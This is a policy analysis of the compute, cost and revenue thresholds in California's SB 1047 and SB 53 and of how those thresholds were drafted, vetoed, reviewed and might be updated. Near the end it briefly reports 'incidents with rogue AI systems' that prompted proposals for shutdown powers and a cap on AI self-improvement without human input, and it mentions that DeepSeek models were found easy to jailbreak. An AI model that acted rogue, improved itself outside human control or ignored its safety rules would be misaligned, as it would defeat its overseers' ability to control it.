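The gap between the compute and cost tests was wider for fine-tuning than for new models. At $2 per chip-hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, while $10 million, the cost floor, buys 7.2×10^24. GovOps could therefore have lowered the fine-tuning threshold by a factor of about four before the cost test kept further cuts from having any effect, compared with a factor of 1.4 for new models.

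Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would mainly have changed who was responsible for the modified model. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations, costing $14 million, to fine-tune another developer's covered model. With a threshold of 3×10^25, the original developer has to take reasonable care that the modified model poses no unreasonable risk. Lowering the threshold to 8×10^24 makes the fine-tuning company the developer of a new covered model, so it takes on the duties itself.

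The Assembly committee thought the fine-tuning threshold had a more serious problem than the one for new models. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures that the committee considered roughly right. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. The original developer would have been responsible for fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original compute, even though less than a millionth might be enough to change the model's behaviour. The committee doubted that a developer could take on this responsibility, and wanted the agency to update the threshold once it knew how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe.

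In the June version of the bill, the fine-tuning test had no dollar minimum, so the agency could have lowered the threshold as far as the evidence required. The August amendments limited that solution by adding a $10 million floor. If evidence had then shown that 10^24 operations of fine-tuning could make a model dangerous, GovOps could not have shifted responsibility to the company doing it, because that much fine-tuning costs only about $1.4 million.

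Mowshowitz expected this floor to overtake the original threshold by 2027 as well. For that to happen, the price would have had to fall to 48 cents an hour with the slower chip, or 96 cents with Clark's faster one. A price of 96 cents was plausible by 2027, but 48 cents was much less so.

### Inflation and cheaper computing

From January 2026, the bill would have adjusted the dollar amounts every year in line with California's consumer price index. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, $100 million would become about $116 million after five adjustments. The floor would then rise from 7.2×10^25 to about 8.3×10^25 operations if computing still cost $2 per chip-hour, but it would not change if the price of computing also rose by 3 percent a year.

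Cheaper computing has a much larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more computing performance each year. At that rate, the floor would rise by about half annually, before any adjustment for inflation. Starting from 7.2×10^25 in August 2024, it would pass 10^26 after about ten months and reach roughly 1.8×10^26 by January 2027, when the first regulation was due. The floor for fine-tuning would be about 1.8×10^25 by then, still below the original threshold of 3×10^25.

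Cloud prices also depend on demand, so they may not follow that trend. If a chip shortage raised the price to $3 an hour, $100 million would buy only 4.8×10^25 operations, and GovOps would have more room to lower the threshold. Its power to widen coverage would have depended on a market price it didn't control and that could change within months of a regulation.

In the longer run, the cost test would have raised the threshold automatically, but the threshold would have risen far more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. More models would still have passed it each year, so coverage would probably have widened even if GovOps did nothing. But cheap models would have stayed outside the bill however capable they became.

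### The equivalent-capability test in earlier drafts

The first version of the bill covered cheap, capable models without relying on an agency. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024 as the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A model that scored lower on one benchmark was still covered if its general capability was similar. The draft had no cost test and gave no agency the power to change the compute threshold.

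The words "in 2024" fixed the level of capability in the test by tying the comparison to a 10^26 model of that year. Without them, the comparison could be with a 10^26 model trained by the latest methods, and the required capability would rise every year. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) reported that the phrase had been left in by mistake during an earlier round of editing and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

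It came back two weeks later in a clearer form, in the version that the California Legislature printed on 16 April. That version had two alternative tests. The first was more than 10^26 operations, with no year specified. The second was enough compute that the model could reasonably be expected to match or exceed the general performance of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

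The second test would soon have covered models trained with far less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 model of 2024 with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 10^24 in 2026. Estimates of that rate vary widely, so the 2026 figure could be anywhere from 4×10^22 to 2.5×10^25. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said the bill covered models above 10^26 operations and others "with similar capabilities". It also said that these models would cost over $100 million to train, which could not have remained true for long under the second test.

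The April draft also included the first review clause. It required a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department to issue guidance by July 2026 on the thresholds and benchmarks for identifying covered models, and to review that guidance at least every 24 months. The guidance could have helped developers apply the equivalence test, but it could not have changed the 10^26 figure, which was in the statute.

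By 5 June, amendments had replaced the equivalence test with the $100 million test. The change made the bill much more predictable for developers, whose duties began before training. It also removed the only part of the bill that would have extended coverage to smaller models as methods improved.

The Assembly committee partly replaced it later that month by proposing the yearly regulations. The committee gave reasons for moving the threshold in either direction. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, in which case the threshold should fall. Models trained with 10^26 operations might instead turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously alongside models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations. The committee also wanted to avoid overwhelming the division with work.

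For fine-tuning, the committee replaced a relative threshold with a fixed one of 3×10^25 operations. Under the 5 June text, a modified model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original, which was 10^26 operations for an original trained with 4×10^26. The fixed threshold was simpler to apply, but it needed regular updates to stay in proportion to the models people were fine-tuning. The EU guidelines instead set a relative threshold of one third of the original model's training compute.

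The committee had given the power to update the thresholds to the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board. In August, legislators abolished the division, gave that power to GovOps and enlarged the board to nine members. Mowshowitz attributes many of that month's amendments to suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. The definition of a covered model had reached its final form by 22 August, according to a comparison of the texts from the California Legislature.

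### Newsom's veto and the replies

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the thresholds themselves. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions.

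Newsom also called adaptability critical. He wanted rules that kept pace with the technology and were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In his message he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models but not the yearly regulations that it would have approved. Those regulations were the bill's main answer to this objection, since GovOps had to consider new technology and scientific literature each time it issued them. Newsom could have replied that the regulations could change only two numbers and not the bill's reliance on size.

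Wiener, quoted by Legal Dive, replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", and told Courthouse News that it was a setback for those who believe AI developers need oversight. Both remarks are about the consequences of having no law, and neither shows that size was the right basis for one.

Others doubted that Newsom vetoed the bill because of the size of the models it covered. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, noted that Newsom had earlier worried about a chilling effect on the industry, and argued that he would have been even less likely to sign a bill covering smaller models. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that one reason to treat the most expensive models differently was to keep barriers low for start-ups and small businesses. Mowshowitz blamed the veto on lobbying, political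 ambition or concern for innovation, but acknowledged that the policy analyst Dean Ball took at least part of the message as sincere. The suspicion is reasonable, especially as Newsom signed SB 53 a year later with the same 10^26 threshold, but his objection could still be right even if his motive was bad.

On high-risk uses, Mowshowitz replied that people can use a capable general model for almost anything once it is public, so rules about particular uses come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Only the developer can test the model and build in safeguards before release. This is a good argument for some duties that depend on the model rather than its use, but it doesn't show that training cost is the best way to decide which models those duties should cover.

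Newsom's point about small models was stronger against the final bill than against its early drafts. The equivalence test in those drafts could have covered a small general model that performed as well as a large one. It probably would not have covered a specialised biology model, because it measured general performance. Under the final bill, GovOps could not have covered either model if it cost less than $100 million to train, however strong the evidence of danger. Michael Cohen, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that the state could start with the largest models and amend the bill later to cover more. Because of the cost floor, only the legislature could have made that change.

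## SB 53: yearly recommendations that only the Legislature can enact

SB 53 requires a yearly review, as SB 1047 would have. The California Department of Technology (CDT), which oversees the state government's IT projects, studies the evidence and recommends whether to update the definitions that determine who has duties under the law. Only a new statute can change those definitions. The Legislature could set the threshold at any number or abolish it, but it will stay at 10^26 until enough legislators vote to change it.

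### What section 22757.14 requires

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, CDT must assess recent evidence relevant to the purposes of SB 53 and recommend whether three of the law's definitions need updating, and in what way. They define a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. According to the text on AGORA, the definitions are meant to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards, which was also SB 1047's wording. CDT sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which alone can enact them.

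The word "whether" allows CDT to recommend no change. If CDT recommends a change and the Legislature does not enact it, the existing definition stays in force. A court could probably order CDT to produce an overdue report but cannot order the Legislature to adopt the report's recommendations.

Even a popular recommendation would take about a year to take effect. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, as SB 53 did after Newsom signed it in late September 2025. If CDT recommended a threshold of 5×10^26 in December 2026, a bill setting that threshold would normally apply from January 2028. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would by then be about five times as large as when CDT made the recommendation. Legislators can make a bill take effect at once, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house instead of a simple majority.

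The standards in the review clause bind only CDT. Legislators can raise the threshold to help local companies or lower it after an accident, without showing that the new number reflects the scientific literature. Any bias in the clause towards wider or narrower coverage therefore affects only CDT's advice, which legislators can disregard.

### Which way the three aims point

The clause gives CDT a separate aim for each definition.

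| Definition | Current test | Aim of an update | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later modifications | To apply to models at the frontier of AI development | Usually a higher threshold, but a lower one if efficient models reach the frontier with less compute |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or started to | To apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier | Mostly narrower coverage |
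| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $500 million in group revenue in the preceding year | To apply to well-resourced frontier developers | Either |

The first aim concerns the most advanced models, so it supports raising the threshold as training runs grow. One of the law's findings supports this reading, because it describes a need to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A threshold that covered dozens of less advanced models would meet that need poorly.

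But the clause doesn't define the frontier, and the threshold depends heavily on the definition. Even with one definition, CDT could justify halving the threshold or raising it more than fivefold, depending on whether it relied on known models or on a trend. Suppose it counted every model within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest run in Epoch AI's data is still Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations, which would put the threshold at 5×10^25. If the largest runs have instead kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest will be about 5.6×10^27 in January 2027, which would put the threshold at 5.6×10^26.

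SB 53 does little to settle which figure is right. Its transparency reports must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, but they need not include training compute. Section 22757.14 also gives CDT no power to demand compute figures.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold only if they let a developer reach the current frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. A model that matches the best systems of 2024 isn't at the frontier in 2027, even if it is dangerous. This focus on the frontier is the main difference from SB 1047, whose regulations had to cover models posing a significant risk, however far behind the frontier they were.

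The second aim mostly narrows coverage. A "frontier developer" is anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and the definition has no time limit. A company that trained one model with 1.5×10^26 operations in 2025 and then stopped training large models would still be a frontier developer in 2035. CDT could recommend counting only models trained in the past two or three years.

This aim might widen coverage in one case. Suppose a company takes another developer's model, trained with 9×10^25 operations, and adds 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The count includes the original run, so the total is 1.4×10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and this company has used only 5×10^25. It isn't clear whether the company has duties, and the original developer may have none. If the new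 model is among the best in the world, covering the company that made it would serve this aim.

CDT could also recommend changing which operations count toward the threshold. Unlike the EU's recital 111, SB 53 doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic data. Including it would cover more models without changing the threshold number.

### The $500 million test

The revenue test determines which frontier developers have the law's heaviest duties. It counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a parent company with it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't adjust its dollar amount for inflation.

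The real value of the revenue threshold therefore falls every year. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million in 2036 will be worth about $372 million in 2026 dollars. A company whose sales only keep up with inflation will eventually exceed the threshold, so the lack of indexing slowly widens coverage.

For most AI companies, this effect is tiny compared with their own growth. A developer with $100 million of revenue in 2026 that doubles its sales every year will earn $800 million in 2029 and, if it has also trained a frontier model, will have the heavier duties from January 2030. If its revenue grew only with inflation, it would take more than 50 years to pass $500 million.

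The revenue test becomes more important as computing gets cheaper. Under the assumptions used above for SB 1047, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million in 2024. If a dollar buys 49 percent more computing each year, the same training run will cost about $19 million in 2029. Many more small companies could then become frontier developers, and it would mainly be the revenue test that kept them out of the stricter tier.

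Revenue is also an imperfect measure of resources. A start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors but sells nothing is well-resourced, yet it falls below the $500 million revenue threshold. The third aim would support adding a measure of funding or spending, which would widen coverage. It would equally support raising the threshold every few years to keep up with inflation.

Raising the compute threshold affects both tiers, because a company must be a frontier developer to be a large frontier developer. If the Legislature raised the threshold to 10^27, a company with $100 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with 8×10^26 operations would have no duties under either tier. Nobody has publicly confirmed a training run above 10^27, so that increase could leave very few developers covered by the law, or none that outsiders could identify.

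### What CDT must weigh

The clause also lists factors for CDT to consider, including input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

CDT must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. The strongest constraint on its recommendations is that they must also "align with" any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, to the extent consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress chose a threshold of 10^25 or 10^27, for example, CDT would normally have to recommend the same number.

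When the law firm Morrison Foerster published *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* in September 2026, Congress had not enacted a comprehensive framework for AI, so there was no general federal definition to follow. President Trump's June 2026 order uses the term "covered frontier model", but an executive order is probably neither a law nor a regulation for this purpose. The order would also be a poor template for California, because developers can't predict the outcome of its classified process and outsiders can't check it.

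CDT may consider the EU's 10^25 threshold as an international standard, but it doesn't have to align with it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for following shared national and international standards, so that developers don't have to comply with a dozen state definitions. It cites a Michigan bill with no compute test, which would cover any company that had spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Common definitions would save companies legal work, but the EU and the United States have not agreed on a number, so CDT would have to choose which standard to follow.

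Where possible, CDT should also prefer definitions that let a developer determine its status before it starts training or releases a model, that are simple to apply, and that people outside the company can verify.

A fixed number of operations does well on the first two criteria but less well on verification, because outside estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. A capability test has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because outsiders can repeat it once a model is public, but a developer can only guess the score before training. A threshold tied to the largest training run does badly on early determination and verification.

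The revenue test also has a timing problem. A company with $450 million of revenue in 2025 might start training in November 2026, then enter the stricter tier in January 2027 because it earned $600 million in 2026. If the company is private, outsiders may not be able to check either figure.

On balance, these considerations favour keeping a fixed compute threshold and updating it. But they are only preferences, so CDT could still recommend a capability test if compute had become a bad enough measure.

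### Two readings of the review

Within weeks, commentators disagreed about the purpose of the review. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, presented it as a response to the possibility that better algorithms would let developers train risky models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would call for a lower threshold. A client note from the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), instead presented it as a response to "scope creep", in which cheaper computing and more investment bring more developers over the threshold, so that it would need to be raised.

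The clause's aims fit Orrick's reading better, because they all refer to the frontier or well-resourced companies. Carnegie's reading has some support in the drafting history. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm might fall, and that CDT could recommend criteria based on capabilities.

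Carnegie's example is weaker than its general point. It mentioned DeepSeek's latest models, which the threshold would not cover even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak (get to ignore their safety rules) than similar American models. But SB 53 is about catastrophes, and a model that is easy to misuse isn't necessarily capable of causing one. To include such models under the present aims, CDT would have to show that they were at the frontier.

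If the Legislature leaves the threshold unchanged, Orrick's concern will become more pressing each year. A post on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2030. The number of large frontier developers would grow more slowly, since one company may train many of those models and some developers will not meet the revenue test.

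### What the California Report recommended

In June 2025, the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. In the report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues didn't propose a number for a compute threshold. They agreed with earlier work that no single measure would suit every purpose, because AI systems pose different risks and policies have different aims.

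They compared thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the relevant quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Legislators turned these criteria into the practical considerations that CDT must weigh.

The group cited the EU's designation criteria and scientific panel as examples of flexibility. It wanted a mechanism "to change the metrics altogether" as well as one to update the numbers, whatever measure policymakers chose.

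This advice was stronger than the usual remark that thresholds need updating. A regulator that can only change a compute threshold has no good response if compute stops predicting risk. The legal research institute LawAI made a similar case for updating that spring in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on the draft report. It warned that more efficient algorithms and techniques such as distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete, though it also defended thresholds as useful.

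SB 53 follows the advice on substance, since CDT can recommend any kind of definition. It is more doubtful that a yearly report to the Legislature amounts to a "mechanism", because the Legislature could always amend the law without one. The clause adds only expert advice and a regular occasion to consider it.

### The Attorney General's power in the July 2025 draft

An earlier version of SB 53 had a much stronger mechanism, which would have let the Attorney General, California's elected chief law officer, redefine by regulation which developers the bill covered. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill in July, it applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The Attorney General's definition would have replaced this one on 1 January 2027, or when it was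 adopted if that was later.

The committee's summary said that the bill "permits" the Attorney General to update the definition by January 2027 and every year after that, but its commentary said that the Attorney General "is required" to do so from 2027. The difference had limited practical importance because, under the fallback, the old definition would have remained in force after a missed deadline either way.

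The new definition would have had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. Within that limit, the Attorney General could have raised or lowered the compute threshold, or replaced it with a test based on capabilities or money. For example, a regulation could have raised the threshold to 5×10^26 as the largest models grew, or lowered it to 5×10^25 if a well-resourced developer had built a frontier model with unusually little compute.

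The draft barred the Attorney General from extending the law to smaller or less advanced developers "without authorization in subsequently enacted legislation", in the committee's words. If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers, or those "significantly behind the frontier", might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a prompt report to the Legislature with a proposal for managing that risk.

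The Attorney General could therefore have exempted any number of developers by raising the threshold, but could have added new ones only if they had high revenue and were advanced. If a company with $20 million in revenue had trained a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Attorney General could have warned the Legislature but could not have regulated the company. SB 1047's cost floor would have limited its regulator in much the same way.

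### Why legislators removed it

A floor analysis from the California Legislature shows that the 2 September 2025 version of SB 53 still let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027. Amendments on 5 September removed that power and instead had the California Department of Technology (CDT) offer guidance to the Legislature, according to the next analysis (California Legislature, 2025).

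The Assembly committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The others included dropping independent audits, raising the revenue test to $500 million from the $100 million the committee had proposed in July, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis doesn't say which opponents objected to the Attorney General's power or why. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written by the policy tracker MultiState while the provision was still in the bill, suggests a reason. It says the provision would keep the law up to date but also give the Attorney General "a ton of power" over developers.

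The change also has a reasonable justification that doesn't depend on lobbying. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and under the July draft the same office would have decided who had to comply and then sued those who didn't. Companies could reasonably prefer that elected legislators decide whom the law covers. But legislation takes longer, and the Legislature may never act.

Testimony at the committee's hearing on 11 September points to a negotiated deal. According to the transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including the administration. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, described the last amendments as the outcome of talks with stakeholders and the governor's office. The concession therefore probably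 helped secure Newsom's signature, though neither said the governor had demanded this particular change.

The California Chamber of Commerce told the hearing that it still opposed the bill unless amended, and two technology associations took the same position. Anthropic supported the bill, and the committee approved it by 12 votes to 1. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law, and the amendments support that account.

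The July draft's concern about smaller developers remains in the enacted text only as a finding. It says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But SB 53 no longer requires any official to tell the Legislature when that time has come. CDT could raise the matter in its yearly report, but its formal task is to keep the definitions focused on the frontier.

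### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected input for its first review through an online form, with a separate field for each of the three definitions and one for other comments. It planned information sessions on how to take part and accepted only responses that arrived before 1 June 2026. In its privacy notice, the department reserved the right to publish every response with the sender's name, but none were on the page in May, when it was still accepting responses.

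The form also told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information. This was sensible because CDT might publish the responses, but it makes the review harder. To locate the frontier, CDT most needs training compute figures, which developers often treat as trade secrets. CDT may have to rely on public estimates unless companies supply better figures another way.

CDT's report is due on 1 January 2027. California's register of agency reports showed no filing as of 7 August 2026. The register lists a due date for every year to 2039.

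### A proposal to cover all AI developers

A much broader proposal was published first. In September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch". GovOps, the agency that would have set SB 1047's thresholds, published its recommendations on 18 November.

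According to the Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy models. The state could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

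If "all AI companies" is taken literally, the compute threshold would be irrelevant to the baseline duties. A ten-person start-up would have to meet the standards even if it had never trained a large model. At the 2025 hearing, Wiener defended SB 53 by arguing that start-ups should not have the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI. A uniform baseline would partly abandon that compromise, though the state could keep the baseline light and reserve the costly duties for large developers.

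The governor's office may not mean "all" literally. The same announcement describes the plan as independent oversight of "powerful AI models", and LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) presents the shutdown power as aimed at two of the largest developers. Testing at every stage would be expensive for small companies, and there would probably be too few auditors to do it. Legislators who turned the recommendations into a bill would probably want a threshold for the heavier duties, and 10^26 would be the obvious starting point.

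Two think tanks have also assessed SB 53 this autumn. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for Carnegie, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It says SB 53 should not be the "final chapter". Its summary calls for stronger evaluation, better information on serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, but not for a different threshold. One of its writers, Cuéllar, co-led the group behind the California Report, so its sympathetic view of SB 53 is unsurprising. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, groups California with New York and Illinois as states that oversee the most powerful models through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Setting standards for every developer would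 move California away from that approach.

Newsom leaves office in January, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra's pledge doesn't commit him to every recommendation, and the Legislature may narrow them as it narrowed SB 53.

Wider coverage now looks more likely to come from a new bill than from CDT's review. A bill based on the GovOps report would need the same votes as one based on CDT's advice. The new proposal is also backed by a governor-elect's promise and isn't limited to the frontier, while CDT has to aim its recommendations there. CDT is part of GovOps, so the two are unlikely to disagree openly, but CDT's report could instead address how high the threshold should be for the strictest duties.

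In one bill, the Legislature could set baseline standards for every developer and raise the threshold for the strictest duties from 10^26 to 5×10^26 operations. A developer that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations would then lose some of its current duties but have to meet the baseline standards. Those standards would also apply to thousands of companies that SB 53 does not cover now.
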